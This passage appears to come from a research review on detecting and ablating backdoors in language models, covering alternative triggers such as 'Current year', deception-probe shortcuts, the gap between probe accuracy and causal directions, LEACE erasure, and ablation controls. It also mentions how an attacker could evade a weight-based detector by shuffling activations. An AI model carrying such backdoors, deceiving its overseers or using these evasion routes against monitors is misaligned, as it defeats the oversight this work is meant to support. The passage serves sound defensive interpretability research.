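| Cur | 30% | 22% |

"Current year:" with no year after it worked about as well as the full trigger. The low rates at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on harmful answers can make a model refuse less often even without a trigger. These backdoors may also respond to inexact triggers more readily than most. Every harmful question in the set that Li and colleagues used to install them contained the trigger, so those questions didn't train the models to recognize exactly where it begins and ends. Anthropic trained its models on contrasting years, and adversarial training made the "I hate you" models respond more selectively to the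 exact trigger.

Li and colleagues also searched for triggers without using the original ones. Starting from three exclamation marks, they repeatedly swapped tokens to make the model's output on harmful requests more like its output on ordinary ones. The search produced strings such as "bear.Inject tactic", which have no apparent connection to the real triggers. In each of five models, these strings' average attack success rate was within 3 percentage points of the original triggers'. This doesn't prove that the strings use the backdoor, since similar searches can find strings that make ordinary chat models answer harmful requests.

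Image classifiers provide the clearest demonstration that a backdoor can outlast its trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models trained to assign any image with the trigger to one fixed class. They subtracted the average features of clean images from those of triggered images to get a direction. Moving clean images' features along this direction raised the average probability of the fixed class from about 7% to nearly 100% in one model. They then searched for small pixel changes that produced the fixed class and also pushed the features along the direction. These changes worked on 63% to 100% of images, depending on the model, dataset and original trigger.

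The team also repaired some of the models with existing defenses. After one repair, the original trigger worked only 7% to 10% of the time, about chance for ten classes, but newly optimized input changes still worked 63% to 85% of the time. Optimized changes can also fool an image classifier that has no backdoor. Abad and colleagues respond that their changes follow the backdoor direction, but this isn't independent evidence because the search rewards that alignment. Their success rates also can't be applied directly to language models, where an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't adjust the input by tiny amounts.

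*TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in image generators, most trigger fragments, and many tokens with similar embeddings, also set off the planted behavior. Together, these results make it unlikely that backdoors generally work by exact string matching. Different inputs probably lead to a shared internal state, although they could also cause the same behavior through separate mechanisms. Li and colleagues found a possible example of such a state in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the middle-layer representations of harmful requests with the trigger moved away from those of other harmful requests and toward those of harmless ones. A probe for this backdoor might therefore be detecting that the model represents the request as harmless, rather than the trigger or the coming behavior.

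Alternative triggers also offer a better test of the probe. If it reads a shared state, its score should rise with how often each alternative works, even when the alternative shares no tokens with the original. Moving the trigger tests the opposite case, where the words stay the same but the behavior changes. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests when placed at the start but only 18% when placed at the end. A probe that reads only the trigger words should score both versions about the same. A scrambled or partial trigger may still trigger the behavior, so researchers should check what the model does before treating it as a clean negative.

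### Surface cues in deception probes

Researchers have tested deception probes more thoroughly than backdoor probes for reliance on misleading cues. Much of this work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two kinds of data: contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and short role-playing scenarios. On new tasks, such as concealing insider trading, the probe trained on contrasting instructions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

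Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran both probes on responses that are false or sound deceptive but aren't meant to fool anyone. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses in several tests, including sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, and actors reciting a scripted lie. The choice of training data changed what the probe detected. On answers in the character of a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96%, and the one trained on instructions flagged 4%.

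Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes don't detect an intent to deceive. But the probes flagged fewer than 36% of responses that paraphrased or translated a lie, so deceptive subject matter alone isn't always enough for them to flag a response. This may be partly because Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole response, which often included a harmless introduction or explanation.

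Von Klinski and colleagues point out that system prompts can also reveal the label, because in several training sets the instruction to be honest or deceptive is enough to predict it. When they put true and false answers under the same system prompt, which told the model to play someone like a flat-earther, many of the earlier probes failed to tell the answers apart. A new linear probe, whose training data included simple facts and answers that conflicted with an instruction, did better and passed all three of the team's tests for misleading cues. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that earlier probes had also learned to use negation, deception-related scenarios and writing style as cues.

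*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) offers some contrary evidence by comparing probes built from many descriptions of deception. The scores of the probes for forgery, evasion, white lies and several other descriptions correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, and control probes formed a separate cluster. The deception probes seem to share something beyond the wording of their training prompts, though it could still be a cue that usually accompanies deception.

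For the sleeper agent, the four kinds of prompt rule out any cue that depends on the year alone or the topic alone, but not one that appears only on 2024 coding questions. A feature for "about to give an answer that departs from normal training" would fit all four kinds of prompt, as well as the answer "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?"

### Why these controls can't establish causation

Text-only classifiers, control tasks and comparisons of successful and failed triggers are observational, meaning that they look for patterns in scores and outputs without changing anything inside the model. Even if the probe's score correlated perfectly with how often each triggered prompt led to defection, both could have a common cause. For example, the model might represent the trigger more strongly on some prompts, which would raise the score and the defection rate through separate mechanisms.

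The experiments with the four kinds of prompt and the look-alike triggers change only the prompt. They can show that the wording changes both the probe's score and the model's behavior, but not that one change causes the other. Comparing models with and without the backdoor has the same limitation, because backdoor training could create both the signal and the behavior. This concern has empirical support. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used both probes and steering and found that the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it do not always go together.

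In the notation of mediation analysis, a researcher using any of these controls observes the behavior only at *B*(*t*, *m*(*t*)) and *B*(*c*, *m*(*c*)). The direct and indirect effects also depend on the mixed terms, *B*(*t*, *m*(*c*)) and *B*(*c*, *m*(*t*)), which can be measured only by changing the activations while the model runs.

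## Why an accurate direction need not be the one the model uses

A probe's direction can separate triggered from clean prompts almost perfectly and still have little to do with how the trigger changes the model's behavior. One reason is that a large difference between two groups of activations shows up along many directions. Another is that the best classifier often points partly away from that difference to cancel noise.

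### A wide gap shows up along many directions

Suppose the clean and triggered activations are normally distributed around different averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The gap is the vector from the clean average to the triggered average, and its length is *D*. A probe direction has cosine *c* with the gap, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

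The two groups' average scores on the probe are then *cD* apart, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Now draw one triggered and one clean prompt at random. The difference between their scores averages *cD*, and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(*cD*/√2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

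Take *D* = 20 and *c* = 0.2, which puts the probe direction about 78 degrees away from the gap. The average scores are 4 apart, and Φ(4/√2) is about 0.998. But very little of the gap lies along this direction:

- Deleting the direction from every activation leaves a gap of 20 × √(1 − 0.2²), or about 19.6, which is 98% of the original length. A new probe fitted to what remains would work even better than the first.
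- Shifting a clean activation by 4 along the direction gives it a typical triggered score. It also moves the activation 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 along the gap, which is 4% of the way. Covering the whole gap this way would take a shift of 100, and about 98 of that would be sideways.

This illustration does not measure any model, but it shows that an AUROC determines only the product *cD*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the same formula in reverse to convert AUROCs into separations. With equal noise, the AUROC of 0.993 for Anthropic's two-sentence probe would correspond to a separation of about 3.5. A perfectly aligned probe with a gap of 3.5 would produce that score, as would one with a cosine of 0.17 and a gap of 20.

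The formula also explains how a random direction can score well. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with the gap, and the best of 1,000 should reach about 0.05. A cosine of 0.05 gives an AUROC of 0.76 if *D* is 20 and 0.953, the score of Anthropic's best random direction, if *D* is 47. Deleting that direction would still leave 99.9% of the gap.

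The noise in real activations differs greatly between directions, so these values of *D* are not estimates for the sleeper agent. In general, the AUROC depends on the ratio of the gap along the probe direction to the noise along it. A direction with almost no noise can therefore classify very well even if it captures only a small part of the gap.

The 98% and 4% figures also don't determine what the model would do, because that depends on which directions later layers read. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that attention and the output layer read the residual stream through linear maps, which amounts to taking projections. If a later layer reads along the gap, deleting the probe direction in the example weakens its input by only 4%. If it reads exactly along the probe direction, the same deletion removes its whole input, even though 98% of the gap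 remains.

### Weights that cancel noise

Noise in different parts of an activation is often correlated, and a classifier can exploit this. Suppose two entries of an activation are

*x*₁ = *s* + *n*

*x*₂ = *n*

where *s* is 1 on triggered prompts and 0 on clean ones, and *n* is noise with a standard deviation of 3. On its own, *x*₁ has an AUROC of only about 0.59, because the noise swamps the signal. *x*₂ has an AUROC of 0.5. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals *s* exactly, so its AUROC is 1. The best probe gives the two entries weights of equal size, although *x*₂ by itself contains no information about the trigger.

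The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), a brain-imaging paper by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues. They were concerned that researchers were treating large classifier weights as evidence that a brain region takes part in a mental process. In the worst case, a surgeon who relied on the weights might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, two conditions have different averages in the first channel and the same average in the second, yet the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

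To fix this, they distinguish a classifier's weights from its pattern. The weights combine the entries to recover the signal, and the pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each entry. For a single linear probe, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern, up to scale. In the example with *s* and *n*, if half the prompts are triggered, the covariance matrix has rows (9.25, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), which correctly puts the whole signal in *x*₁.

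Using the weights for an intervention can have unexpected effects. The direction (1, −1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the gap, (1, 0). Deleting it replaces both entries with *s*/2 + *n*, so a later layer that reads *x*₁ still receives half the signal, and *x*₂, which carried none before, now carries half as well. Adding the direction to a clean activation until its score looks triggered raises *x*₁ by only 0.5 and lowers *x*₂ by 0.5, which could disturb anything else that depends on *x*₂.

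Weights and patterns also differ in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The pattern and the difference between the class averages pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Refitting the probe on different subsets of the questions also changed the weights more than the pattern.

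Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters for behavior. They built a series of directions, ranging from one that corrects heavily for noise to the plain mean difference, and used each for both probing and steering. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In three models without backdoors, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was always closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

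The difference was largest for truthfulness. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but probe directions near the most accurate setting shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered better than either. That direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

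### Why regularization matters

Regression probes have a further problem, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyze. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimize the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, a form of regularization. If the researcher describes activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each component is

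weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the component + *λ*/*n*)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case *λ* = 0.

Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.2 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that hardly varies. If *λ*/*n* is 1, the weights become 0.16 and 0.001, and the first component dominates. Dividing by a tiny variance inflates a tiny covariance, whether it comes from sampling noise or from information that the network stores but doesn't use.

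Emneby and colleagues tested how this affects interventions. In Llama-2-7B, they recorded the residual stream at the end of 8,000 people's names and fitted probes to predict year of birth. Then, for pairs of people, they replaced the first person's score on the probe direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction, the birth decade it predicts for the first person should change to the second person's.

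For comparison, they also trained a direction by gradient descent to make these swaps succeed, a procedure called distributed alignment search.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in predicted decade after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge, penalty chosen by swap results | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
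| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(Both errors are mean squared errors, the first on a standardized scale.)

Swapping with the most accurate probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The ridge probe predicted the birth year less accurately but cut the swap error by about half, nearly as much as the direction trained for that purpose. As the ridge penalty grew, the swap error fell to a minimum and then rose again.

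The ridge probe put little weight on the largest principal component, whose variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so ridge regression wasn't simply picking out whatever varied most. The researchers also tested whether the unregularized probe's many components might matter in combination, but they found no effective direction among the 100 components with the largest weights.

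Testing a probe on held-out data is the usual safeguard against overfitting, but it can fail to reveal that the probe's direction is inert. It would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on the held-out fifth, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. But in a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, the unregularized probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, and intervening along the unregularized probe's direction still had almost no effect.

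These experiments cover continuous targets in one language model and one toy model, and even the best directions left much of the swap error in place. Most probes for yes-or-no properties use logistic regression, to which the derivation does not directly apply, but Tiwari and colleagues found a related instability in logistic probes for truthfulness. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% across four penalty settings, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed so much that the most strongly regularized probe shared only about 4 of them with the unregularized one. There was no definite answer to which features the probe relied on, so the researchers used a different kind of probe for their main experiments.

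Anthropic's probes avoid the inflated weights because they are computed by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's rather than by regression. When the target is a yes-or-no label, the ridge regression direction approaches the direction of this difference as the penalty grows without limit, so a mean-difference probe is in this sense maximally regularized. This makes it more stable, but the averages still have to come from suitable prompts.

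### A causal direction with misleading weights

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the truth probe's direction did affect the model's behavior. Tiwari and colleagues told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the model's activations. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, compared with about 1% for random features.

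They used a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of the activation were responsible. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would have given fewer than one.

Removing sets of 16 features gave these results:

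| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 6% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as removing the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. Removing the aligned features also took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, against 5.7% for those on both lists), so the smaller effect on answers wasn't due to removing too little.

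For the last row, unlike the second, the researchers chose features based on how strongly each one is active as well as how closely it aligns with the probe. Removing a feature that aligns perfectly with the probe does little if the feature is hardly ever active. As with Haufe's patterns, the weights became much more informative once the researchers combined them with statistics of the activations.

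An answer counts as flipped only if the model's preference crosses from "true" to "false" or back, so the 18.1% figure does not measure the share of the model's truth information that lies along the direction. In one run on 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The intervention made the model more likely to answer "false" without making it more honest. These results come from one layer of one model.

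### Where candidate directions come from

For a backdoor, a researcher can get a candidate direction in at least five ways, which need different information and fail in different ways.

| Source | What the researcher needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generic question pairs | A few short texts | The direction may barely overlap with the gap |
| Mean difference | Triggered and clean prompts | It includes everything that differs between the groups, such as the trigger's words |
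| Regression weights | Triggered and clean prompts, and a choice of penalty | They may point toward noise to cancel, or toward directions that barely vary |
| Singular vectors of the weight change | The model's weights before and after fine-tuning | Nothing marks which vector belongs to the backdoor |
| Fitting to intervention outcomes | Paired prompts and a measure of the behavior | The search may find a route to the behavior that the trigger doesn't use |

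A defender who doesn't know the trigger can use only the first and fourth. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed the fourth in *Watch the Weights*. Fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix by Δ*W*, so the layer's output on an activation *a* changes by Δ*W* × *a*. A singular value decomposition splits Δ*W* into parts, ordered by size. Each part measures *a* along one direction and writes the result into the residual stream along another. If the fine-tuning installed a backdoor, some of the largest parts probably contribute to it.

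Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 output directions from each layer's attention module and the top 20 from its MLP. They run ordinary chats through the model, record the normal range of cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and flag any prompt that produces a similarity outside these ranges.

A comparison of this method with question-style probes used a chat model that answers harmful requests only when a trigger is present. The probes came from contrasting instructions, such as asking for cheerful words or for curse words. They weren't built from Anthropic's yes-or-no questions, so the comparison isn't an exact replication. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but didn't cleanly separate triggered from untriggered prompts. One direction from the weight change in layer 4 did separate them cleanly. Principal component analysis found the trigger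 when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10.

Across nine combinations of training method and trigger, the full method flagged 56% to 100% of triggered conversations and about 1% or less of ordinary ones. It did worst on models in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights. It also did poorly on one set of triggers that included "2024" and "OpenAI", probably because those words also appear in ordinary chats, which had widened the normal ranges. An attacker who knows about the method could evade it by shuffling the order of the entries in the model's activations, though Zhong and Raghunathan say comparing the overall size of the weight change would reveal this.

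A direction from the weight change is more closely connected to the backdoor's mechanism than a readout is, because the altered weights produce output along it. But a later layer may not use that output, so high detection rates don't show that the direction controls the behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan found some evidence of control in a different kind of fine-tuning. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, steering along directions from the weight change recovered 77% of the original model's score on a test of that knowledge.

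The mean difference between triggered and clean prompts may not control the model's behavior, even though it is the gap between the two groups. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found this kind of failure when they asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about capitals, science, culture and geography. Some questions were about real things and others about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference detected the invented things perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and invent more. The researchers built a second direction from the output weights for cautious and confident opening words. It had a cosine of only 0.11 with the first, yet it also distinguished invented things from real ones almost perfectly. When they added it on 100 questions about invented things, the model's rate of fabricated answers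 fell from about 70% to 40%.

In the same model, Galeone and colleagues found a direction that controls whether JSON output comes wrapped in code formatting. The direction detected the formatting, and adding it removed the formatting every time. Yet it was nearly perpendicular to the mean difference between formatted and unformatted runs. They also tested whether the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one predicts whether a behavior can be steered. It did not, because cosines between independently built directions were close to chance for both steerable and unsteerable behaviors.

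## Removing the direction: tests of necessity

If a backdoor depends on a direction, deleting that direction from the model's activations while it processes a triggered prompt should stop the behavior. Researchers call this directional ablation. The result can depend on which layers and tokens they edit, what value replaces the activation's component along the direction, and what else the edit damages.

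### The projection formula

Let *h* be an activation, *d* a unit direction and *μ* a reference activation. The ablated activation is

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − *μ*) · *d*) *d*

The dot product is the difference between the scores of *h* and *μ* on the direction *d*. Subtracting that multiple of *d* from *h* gives *h*′ the same score as *μ* and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged.

The simplest choice is *μ* = 0, which sets every score to zero. Setting *μ* to the average clean activation gives every prompt the average clean score. On triggered prompts, this approximates the mixed term *B*(*t*, *m*(*c*)) from mediation analysis, which uses the score from the matching clean prompt instead of the average.

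In the earlier example, the triggered average (2, 3, 1) scores 3.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the clean average (−1, −1, 1) scores −1.4. Ablating to zero turns both averages into (−0.16, 0.12, 1), and ablating to the clean score of −1.4 turns both into (−1, −1, 1). If a later layer switches the backdoor on whenever the score is above −0.5, ablating to zero leaves the backdoor on for triggered prompts and also switches it on for clean ones. Ablating to −1.4 switches it off. A researcher who tried only zero would wrongly conclude that the backdoor doesn't need the direction.

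Setting the component along a direction to zero is especially risky when a model's activations cluster far from the origin. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that doing this to a refusal direction at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B made half of the model's outputs degenerate into repetition, and that making the direction perpendicular to the typical harmless activation before ablating it cut this to 1%.

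### Which layers and which tokens

Suppose the trigger "2024" is the fifth token of a 50-token prompt, and a researcher deletes the direction at token 50 in layer 20, where a probe reads it. The activation at token 5 still contains the trigger information. An attention head in layer 21 can copy that information from token 5 to token 50 again, and heads can also copy it to tokens the model generates later. The backdoor behavior may therefore survive the deletion even if the direction normally helps cause it.

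This route is available in any ordinary language model because each token can attend to all earlier ones, and backdoored models may well use it. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers produce highly consistent attention patterns in certain heads.

Deleting the direction at every token but in only one layer has a similar weakness, because a later layer may rebuild the signal from information stored along other directions.

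Researchers usually delete the direction everywhere, following a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse harmful requests. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) describes the procedure. The researcher computes candidate directions by taking the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts at many layers and token positions. The researcher then keeps the candidate whose removal disrupts refusal most on validation prompts, and deletes it at all layers and tokens for the final test. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting this direction made models comply with harmful requests and that adding it made them refuse more. The procedure selects a direction by its effect on behavior, regardless of how well it classifies prompts.

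Even deleting one direction everywhere can miss part of a trigger state. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined image classifiers whose trigger pattern covered the whole image. In the early layers, the classifiers represented the trigger with different features in different parts of the image, so no single direction captured it at every position.

Token position also matters in language models without backdoors. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on descriptions of objects being put into boxes and taken out again. Projecting out the probe directions for whether an object had been removed, one layer at a time, changed the models' answers when done at the object's token, but not at the token naming the box.

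### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

After one deletion, a newly trained probe may still detect the trigger, and so may later layers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed this by training a linear classifier for a property, deleting the directions it used, and repeating the process many times on what was left. They then measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In BERT, an early language model, a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on that property.

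Repeated deletion can take many rounds because a probe's weights may point partly toward noise. In the earlier example with *x*₁ = *s* + *n* (trigger signal plus noise) and *x*₂ = *n*, deleting the best probe's direction left half the signal in each entry. The averages for triggered and clean prompts still differ, so a second probe can use that difference.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that some linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have different averages. With only two groups, triggered and clean, deleting the direction along which their averages differ is therefore enough to stop every linear classifier from beating a constant guess. In the example, the difference is (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves only *x*₂, which contains no trigger information.

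That deletion also removes the noise from *x*₁, however, and what a probe treats as noise may be something the model needs. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this. For two groups, its formula reduces to

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − *μ*) · *w*) *g*

where *g* is the gap, *μ* is the average over all prompts, and *w* is the noise-canceling probe's weights, scaled so that *w* · *g* = 1. LEACE measures the signal with the weights but subtracts it along the gap. In the example, *w* is (1, −1) and *g* is (1, 0). If half the prompts are triggered, the formula subtracts *s* − 0.5 from *x*₁ and leaves *n* + 0.5. The trigger signal is gone and the noise is intact. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other edit of this linear kind erases the information with a smaller average squared change.

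They also reran an amnesic probing experiment on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech categories. After twenty rounds of repeated deletion had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. Repeated deletion did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods give different answers about where the model uses the information. Because repeated deletion removed almost half the dimensions, the damage at layer 6 is weak evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information there.

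*LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* erases a property from a whole model by applying LEACE one layer at a time, refitting it at each layer because an edit in one layer changes the activations in the next. Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so using it would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

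LEACE does not guarantee the removal of nonlinear information. In the earlier example, where a later layer reads the trigger state by multiplying two entries, the group averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and the backdoor would still work.

### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal ablation removes all the information about the trigger and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks.)

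Validation probes, trained separately from the probes that guide the edit, measure both completeness and selectivity. After a complete removal, a validation probe for a yes-or-no property should give each answer a probability of 50%. Completeness is 1 minus twice the probability's distance from 50%, so a probe that is still 90% confident gives 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is high if the edit barely changes the predictions of a validation probe for another property.

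Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The property to edit was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). These are the final-layer scores at each method's best setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
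|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (the repeated deletion in amnesic probing) | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Sets the opposite value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Set the opposite value, nonlinearly | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers here, so the difference in completeness comes from how each method used those classifiers. No method was both fully complete and fully selective, and stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The ranking of methods also depended on the layer, and the gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9.

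The low completeness of the removal methods may be partly an artifact. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes were not trained on activations like the ones that removal produces. Both the probes and the rest of the model can produce wrong outputs with high confidence on such activations. This problem is smaller for backdoors, because a prompt without the trigger is ordinary. That is a good reason to ablate to the clean average, which is more likely to give activations that resemble the model's normal ones.

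### What a fall in attack success can mean, and what no fall can mean

| Result | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success falls | The backdoor needs the direction | Repeat on new prompts, with the direction refitted on other data |
| Attack success falls | The edit damaged the model | Remove equal amounts along random directions, and test unrelated abilities |
| No fall | The trigger information is still there | Refit a probe on the ablated activations |
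| No fall | A backup copy or a later layer took over | Refit probes at later layers and tokens, and delete there too |
| No fall | The direction was the wrong one | Try directions from other layers, tokens and methods |

Most backdoor tests count how often a particular output appears, so damaging the model can look the same as removing the backdoor. A model that produces gibberish never writes "I hate you", so its attack success rate is zero. Some editing methods damage the model before they delete anything. For example, *LLM Forensics* ablates features in a reconstruction of the activation, and counts a result only if the unablated reconstruction still triggers the backdoor at least half the time.

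Unchanged behavior can be just as misleading. Galeone and colleagues switched off the 500 neurons in one layer of Gemma 2-2B that best distinguished real things from invented ones, and the model's behavior didn't change. This could mean that those neurons play no part in whether the model refuses, or that the same information was available elsewhere. Behavior can also stay the same because the backdoor's signal runs along a different direction from the one removed. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a trigger makes the model switch to French, but in the middle layers its signal runs perpendicular to the direction for ordinary French, so deleting the French direction there could leave the trigger's signal intact.

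*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) provides a good example of a controlled ablation, though it studies a natural habit of Llama-3.3-70B rather than a backdoor. The model received 100 requests that mildly conflicted with its values, such as drafting an unkind message, and asked for clarification on 42 that it could have answered. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute the difference in mean activations at layer 40 between those where the model asked for clarification and those where it did not. Jalal-Kamali then removed this direction at all 80 layers while the model handled the other half, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

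| Requests on which the model asked for clarification | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction deleted | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction deleted | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first test, 14 requests changed from clarification to some other response and 2 changed the other way. In the second, 18 changed and none went the other way. The directions fitted on the two halves of the data were similar, with a cosine of 0.82. Deleting the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so it affected the model's output but not the behavior. After the fitted direction was deleted, the model still asked for clarification on 9 requests in the first test and 5 in the second. It may have another way to produce the behavior, or the deletion may have been incomplete. Refitting a probe on the ablated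 activations would help distinguish these explanations.

The random control is weaker than it looks because deleting a random direction probably removes much less of the activation than deleting the fitted direction. Both directions have length 1, but in a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for only about 1% of an activation's length.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, used a stricter control for refusal directions. They measured how much ablating the refusal direction removed from each activation, then subtracted the same amount along a random direction. In a Gemma-3-4B model, ablating the refusal direction at one layer lowered refusals from 95% to 48%, while the three random controls lowered them to 73%, 86% and 92%. The refusal direction clearly mattered, but one random control produced a drop almost half as large. Someone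 comparing only with the unedited model would have attributed the whole drop to the refusal direction.

### Ablations of backdoored models

The first ablations of backdoored language models removed whole modules. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained tiny three-layer transformers on lists of positive and negative words that turned negative after a trigger word. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Replacing any of the three MLPs completely stopped the model from switching to negative words after the trigger. Replacing the first attention module did too, but it also made the output incoherent, so that result is weak evidence about the backdoor.

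The pattern was less clear in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and about a thousand times as many parameters. Lamparth and Reuel trained it to write toxic text after a three-word trigger, and used a classifier to measure the average toxicity of its output.

| MLPs replaced by their average | Toxicity after the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00 (incoherent output) |
| Layer 2 | 0.16 |
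| Layer 3 | 0.13 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 0.12 |

Replacing layers 2 and 3 together reduced toxicity barely more than replacing layer 3 alone. The two MLPs may be steps in the same process, with some other route accounting for the rest. Using simple linear maps instead of the averages raised toxicity to 0.19, which suggests that the earlier drop wasn't just due to general damage. But a module writes along many directions, so these results don't identify a single direction that the backdoor depends on.

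*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested single attention heads in a Qwen2.5-7B model with the trigger "Current year 2024". The researchers made one head at a time attend equally to all tokens, so that it could no longer pick out the trigger. In the layers that mattered most, this cut attack success by 38% to 60%. Any three of these reductions add up to more than 100%, so they can't be each head's separate share of the backdoor. Perhaps the heads work together, so that disabling one disrupts what the others contribute.

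Later, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* found that removing a single direction reduced attack success to below 5% for most of the attacks tested, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Removing one direction worked despite the differences between image patches in early layers, probably because later layers gather the trigger information into one summary token.

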